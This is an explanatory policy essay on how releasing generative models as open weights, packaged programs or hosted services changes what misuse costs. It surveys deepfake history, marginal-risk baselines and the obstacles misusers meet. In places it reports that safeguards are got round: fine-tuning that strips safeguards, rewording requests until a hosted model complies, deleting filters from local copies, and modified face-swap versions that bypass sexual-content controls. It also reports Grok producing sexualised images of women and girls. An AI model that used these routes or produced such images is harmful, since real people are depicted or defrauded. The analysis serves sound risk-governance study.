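# How publishing a generative model changes the cost of misuse, compared with offering it as a hosted service

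## Code, weights and hosted services: what each gives a misuser

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, sound or video by following patterns in many existing examples. Its developers can share it in two broad ways, by publishing the files for anyone to download and run, or by keeping the files on their own computers and answering requests over the internet. Most users want something harmless either way, but some have used generative models to make sexual images of real people without their consent, or to imitate voices to steal money. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about how much each way of sharing models helps people who misuse them.

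The disagreement is largely about how much money and effort misuse takes. A published model is often free to copy, but the user has to find a suitable computer and learn to run the model. A hosted service does that work for the user, but its operator can see and refuse requests.

### The forms of release

"Open" and "release" each refer to several arrangements. To keep them apart, suppose a small laboratory builds Herbal, a model that makes botanical drawings from written descriptions, and a schoolteacher wants pictures of ferns for a classroom wall.

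The laboratory started with training data, in this case a few hundred thousand captioned plates scanned from old plant books. It wrote the model code, which is the software that defines, trains and runs the model. During training, this software processed the plates repeatedly and adjusted a very long list of numbers, called the weights, until the model's drawings fitted the captions. The weights hold all the results of training, so the code draws only noise without them.

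If the laboratory publishes only the code, the teacher needs plates, captions, expensive processors and probably a friend who has trained a model before. If it publishes the weights too, the expensive training is already done, and the teacher needs a computer with a good graphics processor and the patience to install unfamiliar software. Herbal is then an open-weight model, which means only that anyone can download its weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a research survey by more than a hundred experts, distinguishes this term from "open source", which usually implies training code, data and a permissive licence as well. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with restrictive licences and no training code.

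An orchid society now downloads Herbal and fine-tunes it, which means training it a little further, on three hundred orchid plates. The result is a fine-tuned variant, a new set of weights that the society can post for others without asking the laboratory. Misusers can use the same technique. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable their safeguards. A misuser who downloads one of these doesn't have to do the fine-tuning.

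A volunteer then bundles the weights and code into a packaged program, with an installer and buttons in place of typed commands. The teacher can manage that. A hosted service is easier still. The laboratory runs Herbal on its own machines and offers it through a web page or an application programming interface (API), which lets other people's software send requests. This makes the laboratory a first-party host. Because the weights are public, a company with no connection to the laboratory can offer the same service as a third-party host. The teacher may not notice the difference, though a different organisation sets the rules and keeps the records.

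| Form of release | Training | Hardware | Installation | Skill | Money | Identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model code only | All of it, plus data | Enough to train | By hand | Machine learning | Computing, often a lot | Can stay private |
| Weights and code | None | Enough to run the model | By hand | Some programming | Computing | Can stay private |
| Fine-tuned variant | None, even for the special task | Enough to run the model | By hand | Some programming | Computing | Can stay private |
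| Packaged program | None, or automatic | A suitable computer | An installer | Little | Computing | Can stay private |
| Hosted service | None | Any device with a browser | None | Little | A fee, or nothing | Often an account or payment record |

The entries describe what the user typically has to supply, but real cases don't always fit them. For example, someone without a powerful computer can rent one from a cloud company, but the company then has a record of their account and payment, so they lose some of the privacy that comes with a download.

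Policy writers usually arrange the forms of release on a scale. The one in *International AI Safety Report 2026* has seven steps, from models that only the developer can access, through chat applications and APIs, to unrestricted release of weights, data and code. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) draws the important line where the weights become downloadable, but concedes that a simple division into open and closed is reductive. The developer of a hosted model can monitor and limit usage, investigate abuse, revoke a user's access or discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and notes that none of them apply to a downloaded copy. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but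 cannot reverse that decision.

The scale is incomplete for studying misuse because it ranks models by what the developer releases and leaves out packaged programs and third-party hosts. Either can completely change what a novice can do with a model, even if the developer does nothing new.

According to *From paintbrush to pixel* (2023), a review of AI-generated art, OpenAI and Google feared harmful fakes and let the public use only filtered versions of their early image generators through a web interface, while Stability AI published its model, Stable Diffusion, for anyone to run and adapt. Stability AI added a licence that forbids nude or violent deepfakes and a classifier that filters the generated images. But Casper and colleagues judge that a filter outside the model is trivial to disable for anyone who has the model on their own machine.

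### Where the argument began

In November 2017 a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" opened a forum of the same name on the site (Volkert and Ajder, *Analyzing the Commoditization of Deepfakes*, 2020). The forum was for videos in which software had placed celebrities' faces on the bodies of pornographic performers. He also made his code public. Until then, Fortune (2018) reported, only academics and researchers had generally used the technique. The code was hard to use, but by mid-January 2018 forum members had packaged it into a user-friendly program (Vice, *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women's Bodies*). The Next Web (2018) judged that anyone who could install the program and feed it pictures could now make such videos. Reddit closed the forum in February 2018, following Twitter, Discord and other sites (DW, *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn*). By then it had more than 90,000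 subscribers (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, 2026). Versions of the code were still in use in 2019, when the Amsterdam firm Deeptrace, which sold deepfake detection, audited the open web and traced most amateur deepfakes to eight public code repositories, all derived from the original (IEEE Spectrum, *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*).

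Researchers who worked on synthetic media (images, sound, video and text that software generates or manipulates) had strong habits of sharing, but they had begun to argue about what they should release. In 2019, the year OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, Ovadya and Whittlestone objected in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* to treating the matter as a choice between publishing and withholding. A laboratory could release a paper, training data, source code, a trained model or a complete runnable system, and could vary the timing and the recipients. Practice already differed. The researchers behind Face2Face, a method for changing a person's expression in a video in real time, kept their code to themselves, while others published code that they had deliberately left awkward for non-experts. Siwei Lyu, a forensics researcher at the State University of New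 York at Buffalo, told IEEE Spectrum that his group never published any code: "It's too dangerous." Ovadya and Whittlestone also warned that restriction might leave a few research groups in control of how the technology develops, and might persuade the public that the danger was greater than it was.

### What misuse costs

What a misuser pays has a fixed part and a per-item part, and to these one must add the risk of getting caught. Fixed cost is whatever it takes to produce the first output: buying or renting a computer, installing software, learning to use it. Per-item cost is what each further output takes in money and effort. The risk of getting caught counts as a cost equal to the chance that someone identifies the misuser, multiplied by what the misuser would then lose. For *n* outputs,

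total cost = *F* + *n* × *c* + *R*,

where *F* is the fixed cost, *c* the cost per item and *R* the expected loss from detection. *R* may itself grow with *n*, since each further output is another chance to leave a trace. A person who wants one picture cares mostly about *F*. For someone who wants a hundred thousand, *F* hardly matters and *c* decides.

In 2019 a journalist spent two weeks and $552 making a single face-swap video with deepfake software, as he recorded in Ars Technica's *I created my own deepfake*. The same year, Deeptrace found services that charged as little as $2.99 per video, according to Piracy Monitor's *Deepfakes have already doubled this year* (2019). At that price, $552 would have bought 184 videos. The comparison is rough, because Deeptrace did not check the quality of what such services and apps produced, and the $2.99 leaves out the work of collecting the around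 250 pictures of the person that most of them still needed. The journalist would not have had to learn the software again for a second video, though a new face would have meant training the model again.

The risk of getting caught is harder to estimate, and misusers act on the risk they perceive. Volkert and Ajder searched hundreds of marketplaces, forums and chat rooms and found almost no trade in deepfakes for fraud or disinformation as of February 2020. They suggested two explanations, that open trading would attract police attention and that the public tools' output was too poor for such work, but their data could not distinguish between them. Plenty of people openly bought and sold sexual deepfakes, and Volkert and Ajder suspected that many of them did not think they were committing a crime. For those people, *R* was close to zero regardless of the law.

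The fact that misuse is cheap does not prove that a particular release made it so. Showing that requires measuring the release's marginal uplift, which is how much easier, cheaper or more effective it makes misuse compared with a baseline of what the misuser could have done without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar idea, "marginal risk", to compare open models with closed ones or with older technology such as web search. If a rival laboratory publishes a botanical model as good as Herbal a month after Herbal came out, the rival's model may be just as easy to abuse, but its marginal uplift is close to nothing.

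### Two claims that need separate evidence

The common argument about publication and hosting combines two separate claims. The first is that publishing code or weights lowers the barriers to misuse only partway, because the user must still find hardware, skill and time. The second is that a hosted service can remove the barriers that remain. Evidence for one claim gives little support to the other. For example, a model could be so large that hardly anyone can run the published weights, while every company that hosts it screens its customers strictly. Publication would then leave high barriers, and hosting would not remove them for a misuser. Another model might run from a packaged program on an ordinary laptop, so publication would remove nearly all the barriers and a hosted service would add only convenience.

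The early evidence on publication comes from people who watched the forums. Volkert and Ajder found that most open-source deepfake tools required some programming and a powerful graphics processor, which put them out of reach for many amateurs. They also found detailed tutorials and chat groups where beginners could ask for help. It seems nobody counted the people who tried the code and gave up, so we have only expert impressions of how high the barrier was. The barrier was also short-lived, since the packaged program appeared barely two months after the Reddit forum opened.

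Tse and colleagues argue that running and fine-tuning the largest current open-weight models takes so much computing power and expertise that the added danger comes mainly from well-resourced actors. They also argue that models needing fewer resources to deploy take less effort to repurpose for harm. How far publication lowers the barriers to misuse therefore depends on the model's size, the hardware people have at the time, and whether a volunteer has already written an installer.

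The clearest early example of what hosting adds is a group of websites that instantly gave anyone a generated face of a person who does not exist, with no technical expertise needed. The method had been available for well over a year before the websites appeared, so the gain in ease came from the interface. Ovadya and Whittlestone cited this as a concrete example of falling barriers. It is good evidence of greater ease but little evidence of harm, since they did not measure how many false accounts followed. Deeptrace's *Mapping the deepfake landscape* (2019) counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, almost double the number seven months before, and attributed the rise partly to the growing trade in tools and services for non-experts. However, a count of videos cannot show how much of the rise came from the services and how much from the free code.

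Today the interface matters more. Nudification services are websites and apps that make a sexual image of a person from an ordinary photograph. The customer supplies only the photograph, and Ding and colleagues describe a business worth many millions of dollars. The operator of a hosted service can refuse such requests, but even large companies do not always do so. In December 2025, users of the social network X made thousands of sexualised images of women and girls with Grok, the chatbot of the company xAI, which was running its own model.

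The two claims are separate, but they overlap in the case of third-party hosts. Volkert and Ajder expected paid services and individual sellers to keep relying on the open-source tools. For some websites, they could not tell whether the process was automated or an employee was manually running the free software on customers' pictures. A customer of such a site doesn't download the software or need a graphics processor, but the result may still depend on someone's decision to publish the software. Counting only the people who run the code themselves would therefore leave these customers out of any measure of publication's effect.

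## Choosing the baseline for marginal uplift

Once a model is released, nobody can observe what its misusers would have done without it, so any baseline for marginal uplift is partly a guess. Two careful people can disagree completely about how much the same image generator helps misusers if one compares it with having no image generators and the other compares it with one released a month earlier.

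### One release, four baselines

Suppose the laboratory that built Herbal publishes the weights of a second model, Darkroom, which edits photographs of people from written instructions. A man with a grudge against a town council candidate wants twenty fake pictures of her accepting envelopes of cash. He already owns a suitable computer. He needs ten hours to install Darkroom and learn to use it, then fifteen minutes per picture, so the whole job takes 10 + 20 × 0.25 = 15 hours. The table compares this with his alternatives. All figures are invented.

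| What he could have done without Darkroom | Hours to get started | Hours per picture | Hours for 20 pictures | Hours Darkroom saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hire a lookalike and stage the scenes (no software for altering photographs exists) | 40 | 5 | 140 | 125 |
| Use photo-editing software | 30 | 3 | 90 | 75 |
| Use a closed model on a hosted service | 1 | 0.5 | 11 | −4 |
| Use an open-weight model that is already available | 10 | 0.3 | 16 | 1 |

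Darkroom cuts a forger's work by 89% compared with using no photo-altering software, and by 6% compared with using the tools that would have been available if the laboratory had not published the weights. Both figures are true, so a critic can cite the first to show that Darkroom is dangerous, and the laboratory can cite the second in reply. Only the second measures the effect of publishing the weights.

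The hosted service is four hours faster than Darkroom because the man has nothing to install, but this comparison leaves out the risk of getting caught. The service may keep his account details and the candidate's photograph. If he chooses the slower download for that reason, Darkroom has helped him in a way that the table doesn't show.

The estimate of half an hour per picture also assumes that the service refuses some requests and that he can get around the refusals by rewording them. If it refused every time, he would fall back on the older open model, which would take sixteen hours. If there were no older open model, he would need ninety hours with photo-editing software. The uplift over a closed model therefore depends on how well the closed model's safeguards work.

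The uplift also depends on the misuser's skills. A professional retoucher doesn't need the 30 hours of learning, so Darkroom saves her 45 hours compared with photo editing, rather than the 75 it saved the man.

### The framework of Kapoor and Bommasani

In February 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and 23 colleagues published *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which proposes a procedure for making such comparisons explicit. More than half of them were academics, and several others worked for organisations that publish or distribute open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI.

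They start from five properties that set open models apart from closed ones:

- Access is broader, because restrictions on who may download a model are hard to enforce. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to researchers who accepted a licence, and the weights quickly leaked.
- Users can customise the model much more thoroughly.
- Users can run and adapt it on their own hardware, without sending data to anyone.
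- The developer cannot take the weights back.
- The developer cannot, by default, see what people do with the model. A company that hosts it does know which model it is running, and could cooperate with the developer on monitoring.

Broader access and customisation make misuse easier, while local use and the lack of monitoring reduce the misuser's risk of getting caught. Because nobody can recall the weights, both effects last. The same properties produce the benefits the paper lists, such as reproducible research.

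Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues adapted the six-step procedure from threat modelling in computer security. The analyst first identifies the threat by specifying who would misuse the model, with what resources and how. A man with a grudge and a state propaganda office are different threats even if they use the same model. Next, the analyst describes how much of this misuse already happens without open models, and then what already defends against it, such as spam filters or criminal law.

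In the fourth step, the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the existing risk. A model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia adds little, and so does one that writes scam emails if the usual filters catch them. The fifth step is to consider how easily people could build new defences, perhaps with the help of the same models. The last step is to write down the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast the cost of running models will fall.

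Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues then checked seven published studies, one for each kind of misuse, against the six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. The table gives their verdicts on four. Lakatos (2023) studied nudification services, Gopal and colleagues (2023) pandemic pathogens, Hazell (2023) personalised scam emails, and Thiel and colleagues (2023) computer-generated images of child sexual abuse.

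| Did the study cover this step? | NCII (Lakatos) | Biology (Gopal) | Phishing (Hazell) | Child abuse images (Thiel) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Existing risk | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Existing defences | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Evidence of marginal risk | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Ease of defence | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | No | No | No | Yes |

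Lakatos's NCII study did better on the fourth row than the other two incomplete studies. It showed that open models had driven growth in the use of nudification services, but did not compare them with closed models or Photoshop. Gopal and colleagues did not compare what a model could tell a would-be attacker with what he could find on the internet. Hazell did not examine whether scam emails written by a model would get past email services' filters. Thiel and colleagues, whose study was the only complete one, measured a baseline. Realistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they examined, and most of the computer-generated material came from the Stable Diffusion family of open models.

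These marks grade the studies, not the danger of each kind of misuse. A column of noes under biology means that this paper did not establish that open models add to the risk, though they might.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues worked through two cases and reached opposite results. In one, they judged that open models pose a considerable marginal risk of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). The existing risk was already large, since people had long used Photoshop to make such images and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020. But people could fine-tune open models to depict a specific person, non-experts could then use the fine-tuned models, and users easily got round the guardrails. New defences looked difficult because the software was already widespread and ran on consumer devices. They thought it more promising to act against models tailored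 to make NCII and against the distribution of the images.

The other case was the automated search for software flaws, where they judged the marginal risk to be low because attackers had used automated tools for this for years and defenders could use the new models too. That judgement assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Models have become much better at this task since February 2024, so the judgement may not hold for current ones.

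The paper also warns people who favour hosted services not to assume that a closed release is safer by nature. An analyst who compares open release with API access must examine how well the API's defences work. Researchers had already shown that fine-tuning a closed model, where its developer allows this, can undo its safeguards. In the Darkroom example, an analyst who assumed that the hosted service always refuses would credit Darkroom with an uplift it doesn't have, because the real service complies after some rewording of the request.

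The framework doesn't determine whether a model should be published. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that it has no method for weighing the benefits of a release against its marginal risk and cannot address unforeseen risks.

### When every step looks small

Suppose laboratories agree that they may publish a model if it cuts a forger's working time by no more than 10% compared with the best open model already available. If each release makes the full 10% cut, the forger needs about 48% of the original time after seven releases (0.9⁷) and less than a tenth after twenty-two, even though no laboratory has broken the rule. If the laboratories had instead compared every release with the best open model available at the start, the second release would have failed, because the total cut would have reached 19%.

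The main objection to marginal tests is that each model can look safe compared with those already available while the total risk becomes unacceptable. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a review of AI developers' safety policies, separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. It found that developers were inconsistent about which one they meant. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the objection to open-weight models, and calls comparing each release with the previous one "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy".

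The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* makes the most hostile objection to judging releases by marginal risk. It argues that a developer can pass any marginal test without slowing down, by splitting one large release into ten small ones. A limit on how fast risk increases would close that loophole, but the writer had not seen anyone propose one. The limit would also have to cover the whole industry, since ten companies that each add 1% in a month add 10% between them. The post compares marginal-risk reasoning to a virus laboratory excusing its poor security because another laboratory is just as careless.

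One reader replied that an extra developer may add much less than its share of the total risk. In the reader's example, each developer has an 80% chance of building a system that could kill everyone, and any such system has a 10% chance of being safe. A third developer then raises the chance of catastrophe from 86.4% to 89.3%. The writer accepted the correction, but the example does little to defend the marginal test, because the third developer can correctly report that it added less than three percentage points to a risk of almost 90%.

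Another criticism is that the comparison itself is often flawed. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines company policies that allow a developer to weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. The argument for these policies is that misusers could simply use the competitor's model. Williams and colleagues point out that misuse stays at the same level only if misusers know about that model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They doubt each of these conditions, and note that moving from a closed model to an open one may be particularly difficult.

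That last doubt matters a lot for hosted services. If a company drops the filter on its image service because an unfiltered open model exists, it is assuming that the open model is as easy to use as its website. But a customer who would never have installed the open model can now get the same pictures from a browser.

Williams and colleagues also discuss legal liability, with NCII as one example. They imagine a man who worked in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two was enough to make him ill. Each mine could argue that he would have become ill anyway, so its failure to protect him made no difference. Some courts would still hold every mine liable.

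Few defenders of the marginal test deny that small increases in risk can add up. Williams and colleagues consider the test sensible in general, because a difference in risk is easier to measure than a model's total risk, which is very hard to estimate when the worst outcomes are rare and there is little evidence about them. They object to using a competitor's model as the baseline. At least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks indicated that they used one as of October 2025. OpenAI's policy tried to limit the risk of this approach by requiring the company to announce any change made on that basis, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

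A more direct remedy is to fix the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk of a given attack without language models, using historical rates, incident reports and expert judgement, and then adds the models, so later releases cannot shift the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends using marginal risk where AI worsens an existing danger, provided that developers define the baseline clearly and state the increase in absolute terms. Absolute terms matter because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

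A fixed baseline has its own drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, Meta and OpenAI, acknowledges that moving baselines may allow "risk creep", but says that fixed ones could hold back a developer while others proceed with weaker safeguards. A fixed baseline also doesn't show how much of the uplift is due to the newest model. Darkroom saves the forger 75 hours compared with photo editing, but withholding it would add only one hour to his work, because he could still use the older open model. A laboratory that looked only at the larger figure would greatly overestimate what it could prevent. Regulators still need that figure, because the smaller one doesn't show how much easier forgery has become.

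It seems sensible to report marginal uplift against both baselines and to have someone track the total risk. The recommendations in the review of pre-AI and post-AI baselines would partly achieve this. The review asks developers to state which baseline they use, be more open about risk factors, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

Developers could also abandon the relative test. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that they open a model only when credible evidence shows that its risks can be effectively mitigated. Under that rule, the existence of a similar open model would not justify releasing Darkroom. However, a laboratory following the rule might withhold a useful model and prevent almost no misuse.

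### Baselines in the 2026 frameworks

The main reference documents have become more cautious about using marginal risk as a standard. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a "high-level consensus" that the risks of openness should be judged against existing alternatives, such as closed models or other technologies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk in much the same way but calls it "one approach". It adds that small increases in risk from successive releases can add up to a large one, even if each looked acceptable, and that it is difficult to estimate how a system will change risk after release.

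According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), established risk management estimates the level of risk before and after safeguards, whereas many AI developers now rely on marginal risk and choose different baselines for it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), for example, OpenAI compared its open-weight gpt-oss models with the open and closed models already available. Such a baseline goes out of date quickly. Casper and colleagues cite research that puts open-weight models only six to twelve months behind the best closed ones, and they say it is still unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* similarly criticizes release decisions that rest on "a moving target" and have no external oversight.

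Tse and colleagues give the most detailed treatment for open-weight models, in a framework written for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes such models. They compare each release with existing tools and proprietary models, and treat the added risk as minimal if the model only reproduces what is already cheap and accessible. Under the framework, a release that exceeds the best closed models needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. One that equals them needs standard evaluations, and one well below them needs only lighter measures.

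This scheme is weak because the best closed models keep improving. An open model that matches them today will fall well behind in a year or two and qualify for lighter treatment, although it will be just as useful to a forger as before. The scheme also measures open models against capabilities that closed services may not let people use. If a hosted model can make a convincing forgery but reliably refuses to, a lower-quality open model may still give the forger something he could not otherwise get.

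Besides the comparison, Tse and colleagues recommend testing what a skilled attacker could get out of the weights after fine-tuning, and repeating the relevant tests whenever the model or its form of release changes materially. They also ask developers to review periodically whether the cumulative trend in capabilities has shifted the threshold for release. Above all, they set "red lines" for outcomes that are unacceptable whatever other models can do, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical harm, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. The list doesn't include sexual images of private individuals, so for NCII the framework depends much more on the periodic review and the shifting comparison with other models.

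## What a user of published code or weights must still supply

A published model helps a misuser only if he can get it to work or someone else does it for him. The forger in the Darkroom example already owned a suitable computer and was willing to spend ten hours learning the software. Most of the evidence on where people get stuck concerns sexual deepfakes, because the people who make them have discussed their difficulties on public forums for years.

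### From a research result to regular misuse

Ovadya and Whittlestone traced the path from a piece of research to harm. Their example was voice cloning, which imitates a particular person's speech and was fairly new in 2019. A gang that already runs telephone scams might consider adopting it.

The gang has to know about voice cloning and believe it would help. Both are more likely if the gang already does something similar, such as editing recorded clips. The member who discovers the technique may also have to persuade a boss to pay for it, which is easier when a respected outsider has vouched for the results.

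Then comes deployment, which means turning the technique into something the gang can use every day. Five things affect how hard this is:

- Talent: the gang may need a machine-learning specialist, an ordinary programmer, or nobody with special skills.
- Reproducibility: a paper alone may leave the gang a lot to work out, while published code and weights leave much less.
- Modifiability: if the software insists on the speaker's consent or adds a watermark, someone has to get round that.
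- Fit with existing operations: a gang that already has callers and a list of numbers can add a cloned voice without changing much else.
- Surroundings: callers in the US could easily fake the number that appeared on a victim's phone, so a cloned relative could seem to ring from the relative's own number.

Whether the gang keeps using voice cloning depends on how profitable it is. If calls with cloned voices are easy to detect, the gang may go back to ordinary ones. Even if cloning works, the gang may drop it because it has no way to measure whether cloned calls do better than ordinary ones.

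Publishing weights mainly makes a model easier to reproduce and modify. A phone-scam gang no longer has to rebuild the model from a paper, and it can alter the files as it likes. It still needs someone who can run them, and the release does not affect its call lists or the telephone network.

A misuser has to get past every obstacle, so the share of people who succeed is the product of the shares who get past each one in turn. Suppose that 1,000 people want to forge photographs with Darkroom. If 30% have a powerful enough computer, 20% of those finish the installation, and 50% of those find the pictures good enough to keep using it, the release creates 30 regular forgers. An installer that raises the share who finish the installation to 80% would increase the number of forgers to 120. If the model also ran on any laptop, there would be 400. But if only 1% could finish the installation, letting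 any laptop run the model would raise the number from one or two to five. These figures are invented, and real obstacles overlap, since people with powerful graphics processors are more likely than others to know how to install software.

Different kinds of publication also help different people. Ovadya and Whittlestone call finished software that someone can use directly for harm a "product hazard". It mostly helps people who have few technical skills, or who are only mildly motivated and acting for fun. A "data hazard" is detailed material such as weights, training data or code, which helps people who have some technical ability but no good researchers. An "attention hazard" merely alerts people to an opportunity, as a news report about voice-cloning scams might do for criminals who had not thought of the idea.

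Published weights are usually a data hazard, but they become a product hazard when a volunteer adds an installer. The remedies for these hazards can conflict. For example, publicity about voice scams may give criminals ideas, but without it telephone companies may see no reason to make caller numbers harder to fake.

Once a technique is easy to use and misusers have found it worthwhile, it becomes much harder to deal with. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this the "access ratchet". A lack of misuse so far is therefore weak evidence that a technique is safe. Face2Face, a method for changing a person's expression in a video, had existed for three years without anyone building an easy product from it, and Ovadya and Whittlestone thought this made harmful use vastly less likely. Another technique that had been misused just as little might need only a few days of programming to become an app.

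### Available is not the same as accessible

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, sorted releases into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, argued that discussions of release had been too narrow, because knowing that a component is available isn't enough to know who can use it. They divided access into resourcing, technical usability and utility. Solaiman works for Hugging Face, which hosts open models.

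Users of published weights must pay for their own hardware. In early 2025, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was one of the two best open-weight language models on a Stanford University leaderboard. To run a compressed version on their own premises, users needed at least eight Nvidia H100 processors at about $25,000 each, or $200,000 before the cost of servers. Running the uncompressed version with room for the longest inputs raised this to $300,000. The other leading model, DeepSeek v3, needed about $256,000 of processors. Fully fine-tuning the Llama model required 3.25 terabytes of memory, the capacity of about 41 H100s.

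A misuser can spend less by renting processors by the hour, and Solaiman and colleagues note that malicious users can also exploit the free credits that cloud companies hand out. Another option is a smaller model, such as the small versions of DeepSeek's reasoning model, which run on a personal computer. Cost therefore keeps people away from the best open models, but not from open models in general.

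Technical usability concerns the software and skill needed to set up a model. A well-designed interface removes most of that work, and Solaiman and colleagues warn that this also helps malicious people with low computer literacy, whether or not the weights are open.

A model is useful only if it can do the job. Polish was not among the eight languages Llama 3.1 officially supported, so DeepSeek v3 would have been a better choice for a propagandist writing in Polish. Neither model produced images, so both were useless for face swaps.

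*Beyond Release* is a checklist, and it doesn't estimate how many people each obstacle keeps out.

### Hard-to-use code, 2019 to 2022

Eight public code repositories were behind most amateur deepfakes in 2019. The two most popular had more than 25,000 stars between them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A star is similar to a "like", so it doesn't show that the person ever ran the program. IEEE Spectrum reported that the code needed so much data, tweaking and time that it deterred most amateurs.

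A year later, two employees of the cybersecurity company FireEye estimated how much a misuser saves by starting from someone else's weights. Tully and Foster (2020), in *Repurposing Neural Networks to Generate Synthetic Media for Information Operations*, reported that training a model to generate convincing media could cost thousands of dollars and take weeks or months. Adapting a public model cost tens of dollars. The slides for the accompanying talk, Tully and Foster's *Repurposing Neural Networks* (2020), list what the original training of three models took:

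| Model | Original training | Adapting it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (text) | Over a week on 32 specialised processors, about $43,000 | A few hours on one graphics processor |
| StyleGAN2 (faces) | Nine days on eight graphics processors | Less than a day on one graphics processor |
| SV2TTS (voices) | About 25 days on four graphics processors | An ordinary laptop was enough |

Tully and Foster adapted the face model with a few hundred pictures of the actor Tom Hanks, and the text model with posts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll factory". If adapting GPT-2 cost $50, its published weights saved the user more than 99.8% of what they would otherwise have spent.

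The estimate covers computing but not the time spent learning how to do the work. Tully was a machine-learning researcher, and he and Foster conceded that fine-tuning wasn't trivial, though it wasn't "brain surgery" either. The results were uneven, and the cloned voice sounded somewhat robotic. But fine-tuning could reduce the risk of getting caught. A program that recognised GPT-2's ordinary output with over 97% accuracy was only about 78% accurate on the fine-tuned posts.

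The influence operations that FireEye was uncovering at the time were much less ambitious. Many used generated faces as profile pictures for false accounts. In one network that promoted the Cuban government, the operators took faces from a public website and failed to fully crop out the box that identified the source. Although they had an organisation and a political motive, they used a website rather than run the model themselves.

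Deepfake developers disagreed about whether the difficulty of using their software protected anyone. Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022), in *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, interviewed eleven developers, moderators and users of one open-source face-swapping project. Several thought that the effort needed to make a realistic video kept bad actors away, and a minor contributor suspected that the developers were deliberately keeping the program hard to use. But one developer described trying to make an "impenetrable area of computer science" as accessible as possible.

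The project's leaders considered a pornography filter but decided against it, reasoning that anyone could delete it from the code and that users would then move to a copy of the program whose community had no ethical rules. Another participant thought technical restrictions would still stop a lot of people, because those who want to make abusive pornography mostly care about the result and don't want to learn how the program works. These views are compatible, because the filter would work on nearly everyone until a skilled person removed it and shared the altered program, which unskilled people could then use.

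The project's leaders relied mainly on refusing to help. They banned people who asked for advice on making pornography, and one told the interviewers, "Best we can do is say, we refuse to support you". This works only as long as the program is hard to use and users can't get help elsewhere, so the developers were weakening their main safeguard by trying to simplify the software. Widder and colleagues had chosen the project because its developers were unusually willing to discuss ethics, so other projects probably did less to prevent misuse.

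More fundamentally, the difficulty of making a convincing fake may not protect people from sexual deepfakes, which can do harm even when everyone knows they are fake. The interviewees were often thinking of political fakes, which have to fool people. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that the harm to the person depicted does not depend on realism. It also cites an experiment in which non-experts made deepfakes fairly easily but with poor results.

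### Paying someone else to run the software

MrDeepFakes was the largest public website for sexual deepfakes until it closed in May 2025. It hosted videos and a forum where members could ask for help or commission a video. Han and colleagues collected its public pages in October and November 2023, when it held nearly 43,000 videos, and examined what deepfake makers found difficult.

The makers' main problem was getting pictures. For a realistic video, experienced members recommended 3,000 to 15,000 images of the person's face, showing different angles and expressions. Members often shared collections they had already assembled, but getting a new one was much harder. Members asked for a collection in 326 threads, and only 8% of those threads received a link to one. Celebrities were easier to target than private individuals because someone had often already collected their pictures.

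Software was the next obstacle, and about half of the threads in the sections on making videos were about troubleshooting. The forum helped a great deal, with four out of five questions getting a reply after a median wait of 3.4 hours. Newcomers with accounts less than 45 days old started 39% of the question threads. If the developers Widder and his co-authors interviewed had refused to help, it would hardly have mattered to anyone who knew about the forum. Han and colleagues conclude that denying technical support is not a viable way to prevent abuse.

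There is also evidence that users removed restrictions, as developers had feared. One free face-swapping program included controls against sexual output, but seven of the nine modified versions that forum members linked to bypassed them.

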